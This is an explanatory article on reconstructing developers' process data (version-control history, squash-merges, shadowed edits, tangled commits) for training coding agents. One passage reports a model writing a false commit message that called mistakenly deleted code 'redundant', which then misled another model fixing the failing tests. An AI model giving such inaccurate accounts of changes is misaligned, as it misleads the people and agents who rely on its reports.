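# Can reconstructed process data teach models how people reason through tasks?

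## What a repository records and why models are trained on it

Process data describes how someone did a piece of work, as distinct from what they produced. In software, the product is easy to obtain because many projects publish their code and its history of changes. But developers mostly didn't record the reading, guessing and testing behind each change. Since 2025, researchers have used language models (programs that learn to continue text) to write out these missing steps, and have trained other models on the result. Most of them want more capable AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. Some also hope that agents that imitate how people work will be safer.

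### One bug fix from start to finish

Waitress is a web server for the Python programming language. When a browser asks a server for a page, it also sends headers, which are short labelled values such as the user's preferred language. Waitress used to trim blank characters from the ends of each value before passing it to the application behind the server. Python treats two unusual bytes as blank even though the web's standard permits them in a header, so Waitress trimmed those too and the application received an altered value. Someone reported this as an issue, which is a public bug report. The fix deleted one line of code, and the change log of the Pylons Project, which maintains Waitress, describes it in one sentence.

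Nobody published a log of how the developer found the fix, so the steps here are imagined. The developer reads the report and guesses that the fault lies in the code that first splits a request into headers. The developer edits that code, but the test still fails. The developer undoes the edit, looks for other places where the server trims text, and finds the line `value = value.strip()` in the file task.py. After the developer removes that line, the test passes. The developer saves the new state with a short message and proposes it to the project, a colleague approves it, and the change becomes part of the project.

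The reading leaves no record in the project. The wrong edit stays in the editor's undo list, typically until the window closes, and the failed test remains as a few lines in a terminal. After the undo, the files on disk are exactly as they were that morning.

The project's version control system has so far stored nothing either. Version control is software that keeps earlier states of a folder of files, so that people can go back to them and combine their work. The most common system is Git. A folder together with its stored history is called a repository. Git stores a new state only when the developer makes a commit. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains that a commit is a snapshot of the whole project, with an author, a date, a message and a pointer to the commit before it. The developer made and abandoned the wrong guess between two commits, so neither snapshot contains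 it.

People usually view a commit as a diff, a list of the lines that differ between two snapshots. For Waitress, the diff is one deleted line. Git records snapshots and computes diffs on request by comparing them. This involves some guesswork, because Git doesn't record renames. If a file disappears from one place and a similar one appears elsewhere, Git by default treats the pair as a possible rename when more than half the lines match.

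A pull request adds discussion and review to the record. The developer's commits sit on a branch, a separate line of work, and the pull request is a proposal to merge them into the main one. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, its page contains the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automatic tests, and the changed files, on which reviewers can comment line by line. In a review, other people read the change, ask for alterations, and approve it or not. The pull request preserves some reasoning, but only what people chose to write down. The Waitress pull request has a title and a short description, which explains that the header's value no longer matched after trimming.

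How much of the branch's history then reaches the main history depends on the merge method. An ordinary merge keeps every commit, while a squash-merge combines them into one. GitHub's *Pull request merges* notes that squashing makes the history tidier but loses the separate intermediate commits. The lost messages are often informal, such as "oops missed a spot", an example from GitHub's *Squash your commits* (2016). If the Waitress developer had committed the wrong guess and then reversed it in a second commit, an ordinary merge would have kept both commits, but a squash-merge would have shown only the deleted line.

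In *The Ground Is Shifting*, Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026) studied eight widely used projects that squash at least some of their merges, and found that between 35% and 65% of merged pull requests contained more than one commit. They took those counts from GitHub's pull request records, so a researcher who collects pull requests can recover more than someone who copies only the main history. Bock and colleagues also note that when a developer commits a function written by an AI assistant, the commit looks identical to one typed by hand, so a human name in the author field is weak evidence that a human did the work.

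### How a model learns from this material

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that came next more probable. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Pre-training repeats this over an enormous and varied body of text, and the model gets better at continuing similar text in the order it was presented. Training on the finished task.py makes the model better at producing files like task.py, whereas training on the report, then the faulty file, then the deletion exercises something closer to repair. This is why process data is of interest. In *Understanding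 by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a repository as only the end of a longer process, and expect a model to learn more from text that restores the steps.

Continued pre-training, also called mid-training, applies the same next-token procedure to a narrower selection of text after general pre-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bridge to the final stage of training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) distinguishes mid-training, which keeps some general text in the mixture, from continued pre-training, which typically drops it. Usage is looser in practice, and Zeng and colleagues use the term continued pre-training although 70% of their mixture is general text. Liu and colleagues found that adding code to the mixture lowered a one-billion-parameter model's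 later loss on Python from 2.17 to 1.89, while adding mathematics, instructions or general questions and answers did not change it. Extra training helps where the text resembles the eventual task, so a coding model that improves after training on reconstructed coding work may owe part of the gain to that resemblance.

Fine-tuning comes later and uses much less text. The model trains on examples of the behaviour its makers want, such as good answers to questions or complete agent sessions. The makers commonly don't penalise wrong predictions of text that the model will never have to write, including the user's request and the output of tools. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which trains coding agents on material from GitHub pull requests, used 68.6 billion tokens of reconstructed work for mid-training and 0.7 billion tokens of successful agent sessions for fine-tuning.

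Behaviour cloning is training a model to predict a demonstrator's next action from what came before. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents it as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situations and actions. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is more text, so behaviour cloning amounts to fine-tuning. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as an average over all the examples, to which each example contributes

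$$-\,\frac{\log p_\theta(a_1 \mid s) + \log p_\theta(a_2 \mid s, a_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(a_n \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})}{n}$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the *n* tokens of the demonstrator's response, and *p* is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to each token, given the situation and the tokens before it. Practitioners can apply this formula to the commands alone or include the reasoning before them, in which case a filler word counts as much as a word of the command.

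The method assumes that the demonstrator acted well and that the recorded situation is enough to infer the right action. Both assumptions are doubtful in the Waitress story. The first edit was a mistake, and if an example leaves it out, nothing in the text explains why the developer looked for a second place where the server trims text. Once the model works alone, a mistake also puts it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely. With an error rate of ε per step, the total loss over *T* steps can therefore grow in proportion to ε*T*².

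### Four kinds of process data

These training methods don't depend on where the text came from. The common format is a trajectory, a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations for completing a task. An observation is what an action returns, such as the contents of a file or the result of a test.

A recorded trace is a log of what a person did, captured as it happened. For *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected such logs from 1,246 professional developers over three days, recording about 4.63 million events. Their add-on for a popular code editor logged eight types of operation, including edits, switches between files, terminal commands with their output, and requests to AI agents. If that add-on had been running, the Waitress trace would have included the wrong edit, its reversal and both test results,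 but not the guess that prompted the wrong edit, unless the developer had typed it somewhere.

For comparison, Li and colleagues had a language model invent a session to match each real one in length and in the worker's job, experience and tools. These sessions are simulated traces, meaning that a model plays the worker and the session does not have to arrive at a real finished change.

*daVinci-Dev* prints the Waitress fix as an example. The text starts with the project's name, the issue and the pull request's description. The original task.py comes next, under a heading that presents it as a relevant file someone has found. It is followed by a language model's explanation of the fault, a commit message worded by a language model, and the edit. The code and the edit are real, but the pipeline selected task.py because the finished change modified it, and the model that wrote the explanation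 had the finished change in its prompt. The example goes straight to the right file and includes no test runs.

Zeng and colleagues reconstruct entire repositories, using a language model to write the plans and thoughts for each file. The pipeline inserts a file's real contents wherever the imagined developer opens or writes it. They describe this as simulation, although every trajectory ends in real code.

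A rollout is the record an AI agent produces by acting in a working software environment. *daVinci-Dev* ran an agent up to four times per task on copies of real projects with their tests installed. About 18,500 attempts passed the tests and 55,500 failed, and *daVinci-Dev* kept both for mid-training. The rollouts contain real error messages, though no person did the work.

| Kind of data | Who acted | Who wrote the reasoning | Are the observations real? |
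|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trace | A person | Usually nobody | Yes |
| Reconstructed trajectory | A person made the result; a pipeline or language model supplied the steps | A language model, afterwards | In part: real files, but usually no real test results |
| Simulated trace | A language model playing a worker | A language model, if anyone | No |
| Rollout | An AI agent | The agent, while working | Yes |

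### Performance, actions and reasoning

The question of whether reconstructed data can teach models how people reason through tasks combines three questions: whether the data improves task performance, whether it matches the actions people take, and whether it matches the reasoning behind those actions. Answering yes to one does not imply that the answer to the next is yes.

There is good evidence that training on reconstructed process data improves models' task performance. SWE-Bench Verified is a set of real GitHub issues, and a program tests the model's fix for each one. A 72-billion-parameter model in *daVinci-Dev* solved 38.0% of them after light fine-tuning alone, and 46.4% when it was first mid-trained on reconstructed pull requests. With stronger fine-tuning, mid-training raised the score by less, from 56.6% to 58.2%. The comparison model had no mid-training, so these figures don't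 show how much of the gain came from the explanations a language model wrote and how much came from the real code and edits around them.

The tests also don't show whether the model works as a person would, because they check only the repaired code. A model that opens task.py at once and deletes the line gets the same score as one that tries the wrong file first. To find out whether a model's actions match people's, someone has to record people working and compare the two step by step.

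Even a close match between a model's actions and a person's doesn't show that they reason alike, because different thoughts can lead to the same act. One developer might delete the line after reading the web standard, another because the test happened to pass without it. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) tested models against records of real online customers. Most models predicted the next action noticeably worse when the researchers removed synthetic reasoning from the training data. But the researchers say they optimised this reasoning for predicting actions, not for replicating how people think, and they recommend recordings of people thinking aloud for that purpose. *Recon* (2026) similarly argues that when a method rewards reasoning only for producing the right action, the reasoning need not help anyone understand the user.

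Better performance also does not show that a model has learned the reasoning in its training examples. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes, using step-by-step traces from a standard search algorithm. They then swapped the traces so that each maze was paired with the trace from a different one. Models trained on the mismatched traces performed about as well as those trained on the correct ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

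Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results with synthetic school mathematics in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Models trained on swapped, and therefore irrelevant, traces answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, but only 16% to 20% of longer ones, barely above the 15% that a program would score by always answering zero. Milder corruption did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers scrambled a tenth of the tokens in the training traces, the model scored 60.1% on the hardest problems, against 58.0% with clean traces, although none of its own traces passed the checks. Even the model trained only on valid traces gave invalid ones for 31.6% of its correct answers on these problems. The researchers note that a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally.

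Both teams chose puzzles because a program can check every step. It can't do that for a developer's thoughts about a stray line of code, which usually nobody has written down.

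## Edits and commits missing from the final history

In the Waitress story, the developer never committed the wrong edit, and a squash-merge would have hidden it from the main history even if they had. A commit missing from the main history often survives elsewhere, but an overwritten edit that was never committed survives only if a program was logging the developer's work at the time.

### Edits overwritten before a commit

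Researchers have to record what developers do between commits to count overwritten edits. Negara, Vakilian and colleagues did this in *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories* (2012) with CodingTracker, an add-on for Eclipse, an editor popular among Java programmers. It logged 38 kinds of event, including text edits, test runs and commits. For each edit it stored the position, the old text and the new text, which was enough to reconstruct the code at any moment in a session. The 24 developers who installed it worked as usual for 1,652 hours in total. Thirteen were students or summer interns in research labs at the University of Illinois, and the other eleven worked on open source projects in fields such as banking and marketing.

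Raw edits are a poor unit for counting because one may be a single character and the next a whole pasted class. Negara and colleagues therefore converted them into operations that add, delete, or update nodes in the program's syntax tree. This tree represents the code's grammar: a method contains statements, a statement contains expressions, and the smallest nodes are names and numbers. They combined keystrokes that continued the same change. Renaming a variable from `i1` to `j2`, for example, takes two backspaces and two typed characters, and these four edits become one update.

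A shadowed change is one that a later change hides from the next commit. If two operations between consecutive commits of a file affect the same node, the later one shadows the earlier one. If the developer adds a node and deletes it before committing, every operation on that node is shadowed, because the node doesn't appear in the committed snapshot.

By this rule, 37% of changes were shadowed. The figure covers only 15 of the 24 developers, because CodingTracker could log only commits made inside Eclipse. Some shadowed changes merely undid earlier ones, or turned lines into comments and back to switch code off and on. Negara and colleagues call the other 78% of shadowed changes authentic. About 29% of all changes (78% of 37%) were therefore authentic but never reached a commit.

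"Authentic" shadowed changes exclude undoing and commenting out, but they include minor edits, such as improving the wording of an error message after writing it. The wrong guess in the Waitress story might also count. If the developer added a line and then undid it, both operations would be shadowed, the addition presumably as authentic and the removal as undoing. The 37% therefore includes abandoned ideas, rewording and small corrections, and the study doesn't report the proportion of each.

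### What two snapshots leave open

Negara and colleagues illustrate the loss with a short method that multiplies its input by a constant. The developer first gives the method and its variable clearer names. Then, to get a more precise result, the developer changes the number type from `int` (whole numbers) to `float` (numbers with a fractional part) and changes the constant too. Finally, the developer changes the constant again to make it even more precise, and commits.

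| | Last commit | After renaming | After the first correction | Next commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | `adjust` | `scale` | `scale` | `scale` |
| Variable | `base` | `unit` | `unit` | `unit` |
| Type of the result | `int` | `int` | `float` | `float` |
| Constant | 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.89 |

A reader of the repository sees only the first and last columns. The result can now have a fractional part and the constant has fallen from 5 to 4.89, so the reader may well guess that someone wanted more precision, and may also guess that `scale` is `adjust` renamed, because both methods multiply the same input by a constant. But the two snapshots are equally consistent with a developer deleting `adjust` and writing a new method. Negara and colleagues think that even a person would struggle to match the two versions. In their data, 46% of the program elements that developers restructured with Eclipse's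 automatic tools were changed again before the same commit.

The value 4.9 does not appear in the commit. It is the only shadowed change in the example and the only sign that the developer looked at a first correction and found it too rough. Given the two end states, a language model could write a session that goes directly from 5 to 4.89, or one that passes through 4.8, and both would be consistent with the commit.

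Muşlu, Swart and colleagues (2015), in *Development History Granularity Transformations*, provide definitions that make this point exact. They describe an edit by four values: the file, the position, the number of characters to replace, and the new text. An edit *e* is then a function that turns one snapshot into another, and a history *h* is a sequence of edits that starts from the empty snapshot ∅:

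$$h(\varnothing) = e_n(\dots e_2(e_1(\varnothing)))$$

Two histories are views of each other if they end in the same code (*h*(∅) = *h*′(∅)). One of the paper's examples inserts the word "public", changes it to "private", and then deletes it. Adding these three edits to any history wouldn't change the final code, so infinitely many histories lead to any given snapshot. Ending in the real code proves only that a reconstructed trajectory is one of these histories. Other evidence, such as a message or a review comment, can make some histories more likely than others, but the code alone isn't enough to identify which one occurred.

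### Tests that developers changed or did not run

CodingTracker also logged test runs, which repositories of that period did not contain. Negara and colleagues followed each failing test from its first failure until it passed, using the sessions of 15 developers who ran tests in Eclipse. The developer changed the test before it passed in 40% of these repairs.

Developers often have a good reason to change a failing test. In the study's example, a test checks that a parser, a program that splits text into its parts, finds five elements in an input. The developer then adds a parsing rule that the requirements demand, which changes the number of elements in that input, so the test is out of date even though the parser is correct. All 15 developers made some repairs that involved test changes. The 40% figure may be too high, however, because the researchers counted any change in the test's package,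 a group of related Java files, not only changes to the test itself.

A commit that contains both new code and a changed test may have been produced in several ways. The developer may have changed the test first and then written code to pass it, updated the test after a failure showed that it was outdated, or weakened a sound test to make it pass. Only the last is bad practice, but a model that learns from the commit is trained on the same two changes in each case.

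The researchers also counted changes that developers made after their last test run and before the commit. Among ten developers, these made up 24% of the changes that reached a commit. The count excluded stretches of work without any test run, so the full share of untested changes was probably higher. It also considered only testing done before the commit. Most of the projects did not use continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically whenever someone submits a change and can now catch some of these errors later. Still, a reconstructed session in which the developer always runs the tests just before committing would portray someone more careful than these ten developers.

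### How far the 2012 figures carry

The study is small and old, and it covers one language and one editor. Privacy concerns made experienced programmers hard to recruit. Developers who ran CodingTracker for longer had more influence on the results. The method counts moving code as a deletion and an addition, which inflates the number of operations, though the percentages should be less affected.

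CodingTracker logged commits to CVS and Subversion, two older systems in which a commit normally goes straight to the team's server. A Git commit stays on the developer's own computer until the developer pushes it, meaning uploads it to a shared repository. Git users can therefore commit half-finished work without showing it to anyone, which may lower the share of shadowed changes in today's repositories. But they can also rewrite those private commits before pushing them, and the intermediate edits are then lost at that stage instead.

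AI assistants may push the figure the other way. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of editor logs from 800 developers, ending in October 2024. Half had become regular users of an AI assistant built into the editor, and half had never used it. Users' monthly deletions, including backspaces and undos, grew by about 102 per developer each month, compared with 7.6 for non-users. The amount users typed also grew faster, by 587 characters a month compared with 75. Developers chose whether to use the assistant, so the differences may have other causes. Sergeyuk and colleagues also cite a finding by Sahoo and colleagues that developers later deleted 18.16% of the AI-suggested code they had accepted.

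These numbers suggest that developers now discard more code, but they can't replace the 37% figure, because some of the deleted code may have been committed years earlier. In that case, the repository records both the code and its removal. A new estimate would have to compare the edits between one commit and the next, as Negara and colleagues did.

*RECAP* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool, an add-on that copies a student's project into a hidden Git repository whenever the student saves a file, and also captures unsaved changes after a pause of a few seconds. In a two-week university assignment, it stored 8,239 snapshots from 41 students, or about 200 each. One student spent eleven minutes going through the same cycle three times. The AI assistant's superficial fix for one error caused a second, and fixing the second brought back the first. The replay shows the alternating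 requests and edits, but because the code made no progress, a commit at the end of those eleven minutes would have contained little sign of them.

It is debatable whether a model should be trained on such episodes. Eleven minutes of going in circles may do little to make it a better programmer, except perhaps as an example of what to avoid. But leaving these episodes out makes people look more direct than they are, which matters if the model is meant to work as people do.

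### Commits replaced or combined afterwards

A commit is safer than an unsaved edit, but it can still be removed from the history. Git computes a commit's identifier from everything the commit contains, including the previous commit's identifier, so any alteration produces a different commit. When developers "change" a commit, Git writes a new one, and the branch's history then includes the replacement instead of the original.

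Amending replaces a recent commit, for example to correct its message or add a forgotten file. Rebasing rebuilds a series of commits, often on top of a newer version of the project, and lets the developer combine, split, reorder or drop them. If a developer alters the second of three commits on a branch, Git also has to replace the third, even if its changes stay the same, because it contains the identifier of the old second commit. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues call this the snowball effect in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025).

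A squash-merge combines a branch's changes into a single commit on the target branch and leaves the branch's own commits unchanged. Bock and colleagues describe a feature that took three weeks, twenty commits and advice from several reviewers, but appears in the final history as one author's work on one date. The single commit can also hide a bug that was introduced and fixed on the branch. GitHub recommends squashing pull requests that make one logical change and contain many small corrections, which is sensible advice for people reading the history.

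The final history can omit substantial design changes as well as small corrections. Coelho, Tsantalis and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests*, examined 1,845 merged pull requests from the Apache Software Foundation. In 30.2% of them, developers restructured code after opening the pull request. The researchers read the discussions of 228 such pull requests and found that a reviewer's comment had prompted at least one restructuring in 133. In one case, a reviewer noticed that two classes contained much the same code and suggested moving the common part to a separate class, which the developer did. If that pull request were squash-merged, the main history would show only the final design, and a model trained on that commit would learn from the design without the criticism that led to it.

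### How common rewriting is

Squash-merging has become widespread. Among 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits each, Bock and colleagues found at least one squash-merged commit in 39% by 2025, up from 18% in 2016. They identified these commits by the pull request number that GitHub puts at the end of the title, so they missed some in projects that had changed that format. Because a single squash-merge is enough for a project to count, the 39% doesn't measure the share of merges that lose commits.

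Bock and colleagues' pull request counts for eight projects give a better idea of how much could be lost. The average ranged from 2.6 commits per merged pull request in React, a tool for building web pages, to 7.3 in Transformers, a library for running language models. Many pull requests have only one commit, so squashing them loses no intermediate steps. The eight projects may not be typical, and they don't squash consistently. The history of Microsoft's editor VS Code, for example, contains both squashed and ordinary merges.

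Amending and rebasing are harder to count because the replaced commits disappear from the repository's history. Rapaport and colleagues used Software Heritage, a public archive that visits repositories from time to time and keeps every state it has copied. They checked 111 million Git repositories, each visited at least twice, for commits that were present at one visit and missing at the next. They found some in 1.22 million repositories, or 1.1%.

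Pull-request branches accounted for 37.57% of the alterations, which fits the custom of cleaning up a branch before merging it. Main branches, which other people rely on not to change, accounted for 11.39%. Another 9.56% came from branches belonging to Renovate, a program that proposes updates to a project's dependencies and rewrites them when newer versions appear, so not every altered history contains lost human work.

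Rapaport and colleagues report 8.7 million rewritten histories in their abstract but 12.5 billion alterations in their results. They don't reconcile the two totals, but the smaller one matches their count of root-cause commits, the oldest missing commits in each alteration, which someone changed directly. The larger one probably includes all the later commits that received new identifiers through the snowball effect, perhaps counted several times if they were on several branches. On that reading, there were about 1,400 alterations for every root-cause commit.

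The smaller total, 8.7 million, is the more useful one for measuring lost work, since no work is lost when only a commit's identifier changes. It still overstates the loss, because in 13.3% of cases only details such as the date or the message had changed, and in a further 10% the same commit was still there on another branch. The percentages for the different kinds of branch also need caution, because the study doesn't make clear which total they refer to. If it is the larger one, a single rewrite near the start of a long branch could count for more than thousands of small ones.

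The figure of 1.1% is a lower bound on how many repositories have a rewritten history, because the archive doesn't include commits that a developer replaced before pushing them. *D-Diff* (2026), which presents a tool for moving changes from one commit to another, notes that developers usually do this on their own computers before pushing, so the earlier arrangement seldom reaches the shared repository. The archive also misses commits that appeared and disappeared between two of its visits, and it records several rewrites as one if they fall within the same interval. Rapaport and colleagues say that an accurate count would require observing developers' own machines, which would make the study much smaller.

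They conclude from the 1.1% that rewriting is the exception. That may be true of public branches, but the figure is weak evidence about private ones. Visible rewriting was also more common in repositories that more GitHub users had starred. It appeared in 0.3% of repositories with at most one star and in more than 3% of those with 100 or more. Researchers who collect training data from popular projects will therefore encounter altered histories more often than the average suggests.

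### What researchers can recover

After a squash-merge, the original commits are usually easy to get. According to GitHub's *Checking out pull requests locally*, GitHub stores the changes from every pull request, and anyone with access can fetch them by the pull request's number, even if the author has since deleted their own copy of the project. The stored changes are read-only, so the project's members can't overwrite them by accident. An ordinary download of the repository doesn't include them, so researchers have to fetch them separately.

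If a developer rewrites a branch that is already on GitHub, the server rejects a normal push because the new version doesn't continue the old one. The developer has to use a force push, which replaces the old version on the server. The replaced commits may become orphans, which GitHub defines as commits that no reference leads to. A new copy of the repository won't contain them, although a colleague who still has them can upload them again.

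A force push does not reliably delete the commits it replaces. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that rewriting the history is not enough to remove a password published by mistake. The old commits may remain in other people's copies, in pull requests that refer to them, and on cached web pages that anyone with the right identifier can open. To remove them completely from GitHub, the owner has to ask GitHub's support staff to delete the remaining references and then clear the unreferenced data from the server.

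Coelho and colleagues show how to find such commits. GitHub records force pushes to a pull request, including the last commit before and after each push. The researchers followed the chain of commits back from the earlier one to the point where the rewritten version began. In one pull request, they found twelve commits that the author had combined into one. In total, they recovered 53,915 commits from 16,668 pull requests, about three per pull request.

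The method is weaker for rebased branches because rebasing can bring in other people's changes from the main history. The old and new versions then differ for reasons unrelated to the author's work or the review. Coelho and colleagues left out pull requests merged by rebasing, and describe recovering the original commits as "not trivial". A training pipeline that only compared the two versions might present a colleague's unrelated change as the author's next step.

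Software Heritage offers a second way to recover missing commits, and it doesn't depend on GitHub's records. Rapaport and colleagues could compare the old and new versions of millions of commits only because the archive had kept both. But it also keeps things that people had good reason to withdraw, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model on recovered commits. In about 75,000 repositories, people had rewritten the history in ways that removed files whose names suggest passwords, private keys or similar secrets, and inspection of a sample confirmed that such files did contain them.

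None of these routes recovers edits that the developer never committed. Recording those edits requires a tool that runs during the work. *Tracybot* (2026) describes one for developers who work with AI agents. It takes a snapshot just before each agent edit and each commit, and stores the snapshots in Git outside the normal history. If the developer later amends or rebases a commit, the tool links the replacement to the original snapshots. The local record can include experiments that the developer discards, but before sharing the record, the tool removes snapshots that touched none of the committed files. This protects private material, but colleagues and researchers will not see an experiment that took place entirely in a file the developer never committed.

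Muşlu and colleagues propose recording every edit in a separate Git repository and letting people regroup the edits as they need. One operation collapses several edits into a group, another expands the group, and a third reorders edits. A squash-merge resembles the first operation, but the main history doesn't keep the individual commits needed to expand the result. They left evaluation of the design to later work.

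The edits are regrouped because a complete log is hard to use. It suits research on how developers behave, but someone trying to understand a bug fix needs the code just before and just after the repair, without thousands of keystrokes in between. Ordinary commits often don't isolate the repair either, because developers commit it together with other work they did at the same time.

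## Commits that mix several tasks

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes when it averages an empty list. A developer finds the function responsible and commits this change, in which minus signs mark the old lines and plus signs the new ones:

```diff
 def average(values):
-    """Retrun the mean of a list."""
-    t = sum(values)
-    return t / len(values)
+    """Return the mean of a list."""
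+    total = sum(values)
+    return total / len(values) if values else 0
```

The old code divided by zero when the list was empty, and the check at the end of the last line fixes that bug. The developer also renamed the variable `t` to `total` and corrected a spelling mistake in the documentation. A commit like this, which serves several unrelated purposes, is called a tangled commit. Even the last line is tangled, since it contains both the new name and the fix.

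A language model that has to explain the whole diff as one plan could write: "This function is hard to follow. I'll clarify its description and variable names first, so that I can handle the empty list safely." This explanation accounts for every line, but it turns a spelling correction into preparation for a bug fix. The developer may have noticed the misspelling only while waiting for the tests to run. It is harder to tell whether the rename was preparation, because some developers do rename variables to understand code before they change it, and the diff would look the same either way.

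*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a model invented a purpose for a code change. A coding agent working on a project called poethepoet mistakenly deleted code that adds line breaks to the program's help text, and eight tests began to fail. Another model then split the agent's large patch into smaller commits and wrote a message for each. In one message, it wrote that the line breaks were "redundant" because "callers already handle line breaks", which was false. A third model, which could read this message, had to fix the failure. In one attempt, it found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but its reasoning kept returning to the message and the possibility that the tests were wrong, until it ran out of steps. In another attempt, its reasoning included similar doubts, but it restored the code anyway.

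Commit messages written by people don't reliably separate a commit's purposes either. A widely used convention starts each message with a single type, such as `fix` or `docs`. Koh, Walkinshaw and Shin (2026) point out in *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* that any other purpose then goes unrecorded.

### How common tangling is

Tangling is hard to measure, as an early count shows. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) reports that Herzig and Zeller (2013) examined 3,047 bug-fixing commits from five Java projects. They judged 298 to be tangled and 251 not, and could not classify the other 2,498. Herbold and colleagues give the resulting estimate as at least 15%, which doesn't follow directly from these totals, since 298 is about 10% of all the commits and 54% of those classified. The 54%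 can't safely be applied to all the commits either, because the classified ones were probably simpler.

Hou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning*, randomly sampled 374 commits from Lean and 360 from Nancy, both C# projects, without restricting the samples to bug fixes. Two of the researchers labelled every commit independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They found that 32% of the Lean commits and 36% of the Nancy commits were tangled.

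Herbold and colleagues went into finer detail by asking what each changed line was for. They recruited researchers and practitioners, offering co-authorship to those who labelled at least 200 commits and helped review the paper. Four people independently labelled each of the 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. A label counted as agreed if at least three of the four chose it. In the last column, production code means the Java files that make up the program, excluding tests and examples.

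| What the line was for | All changed lines | Production code |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the bug | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Spacing and layout | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No agreement, but nobody chose "bug fix" | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| No agreement, and at least one person chose "bug fix" | 8.9% | 14.3% |

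Only a quarter of the lines in these bug fixes clearly repaired a bug. In production code, the share was about half overall and 75% in the median commit. The overall share was lower because a few large commits contained many lines that did something else.

The paper gives two sets of ranges for the share of a bug-fixing commit that repairs the bug. The abstract gives 17–32% of all changes and 66–87% of changes to production code, while the results section gives 22–38% and 69–93%. The 38% figure counts every disputed line as part of the repair. In both sets, the repair makes up less than half of all changes in a typical bug-fixing commit but most of the changes to production code.

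### Why the estimates differ, and which tangling matters

Some studies count tangled commits, while others count tangled files or lines. A commit with one unrelated line counts as a whole tangled commit in the first kind of study, but adds only one line to a count of tangled lines. Studies also disagree about whether a test or a comment counts as a separate purpose. Herbold and colleagues checked how much these choices matter by regrouping their line labels to imitate earlier definitions. Mills and colleagues (2020) had found that between 32% and 50% of file changes in bug fixes were tangled, and Herbold and colleagues got 39–48% with similar criteria. They could not reproduce the 28% that Kochhar and colleagues (2014) had reported for much the same quantity, so definitions don't explain all the differences between studies.

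They also distinguish benign tangling from problematic tangling. Adding a test along with a fix is good practice, and a researcher who wants only the repair can usually remove test files by their names and folders. Refactorings and unrelated improvements inside production code are harder to remove. For research on automatic program repair, between 12% and 35% of the bugs had problematic tangling. For locating the file that contains a bug, only 9–23% did, since a file with one repaired line and ten unrelated ones is still the right file. Across all the uses they considered, the estimates range from 3% to 47% of bugs. The low estimates are for the case where disputed lines belong to the repair and software can detect every refactoring, and the high estimates are for the opposite case.

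Reconstructing someone's work requires a different rule for which changes belong to the task. A test written for the fix is part of the same task, so filtering it out would lose a real step. A spelling correction is harmless to a program that locates bugs, but a model that has to explain the whole commit may produce a false motive for it. Filtering out documentation would solve that problem in the `average` example, but it would also remove documentation that the developer updated because of the fix. The rename would remain because it is on the same line as the repair.

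A few commits labelled as bug fixes contain no repair. Herbold and colleagues found one that only added tests, because an earlier fix for another problem had already removed the bug. Another changed only the project's change log, and the repair was in the previous commit. A model told that either commit fixes the bug would have to explain a repair that the commit doesn't contain.

### Separating the tasks automatically

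If software could split tangled commits correctly, a pipeline could get a separate explanation of each part. Many splitting methods start from dependencies between changed lines. One line depends on another if it uses a value that the other sets, or if the other determines whether it runs. These methods build a graph with the lines as points and the dependencies as links, then use a clustering algorithm to group closely linked points.

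Grouping edits by their dependencies in the code can join unrelated edits or separate related ones. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Atomizer*, describe two edits in the project shadow-maint. One changed a variable's declaration to stop a compiler warning, and the other corrected a function's name. Methods based on dependencies group these edits because both involve the same variable, although they solve different problems. Hou and colleagues show the opposite error with three edits to a test in the search engine Elasticsearch. The edits create an index, query it and delete it, so they clearly belong together, but none depends on another in the code. In their samples, 71% of commits from Lean and 62% from Nancy contained related changes without such a link.

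A log of the developer's edits records the order and timing of changes, which a commit does not. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that records code each time a developer saves it in Pharo, a programming environment. The tool can separate two successive changes to the same line, where a commit would show only the second. For each pair of changes, it computes 13 measures of how they are related. The most useful were the time between the two changes, the number of other changes in between, and whether both were in the same class. A trained classifier turns the measures into a probability that the pair belongs together. The tool then clusters the changes, starting with each one on its own and merging the most similar groups until the similarity falls below a threshold.

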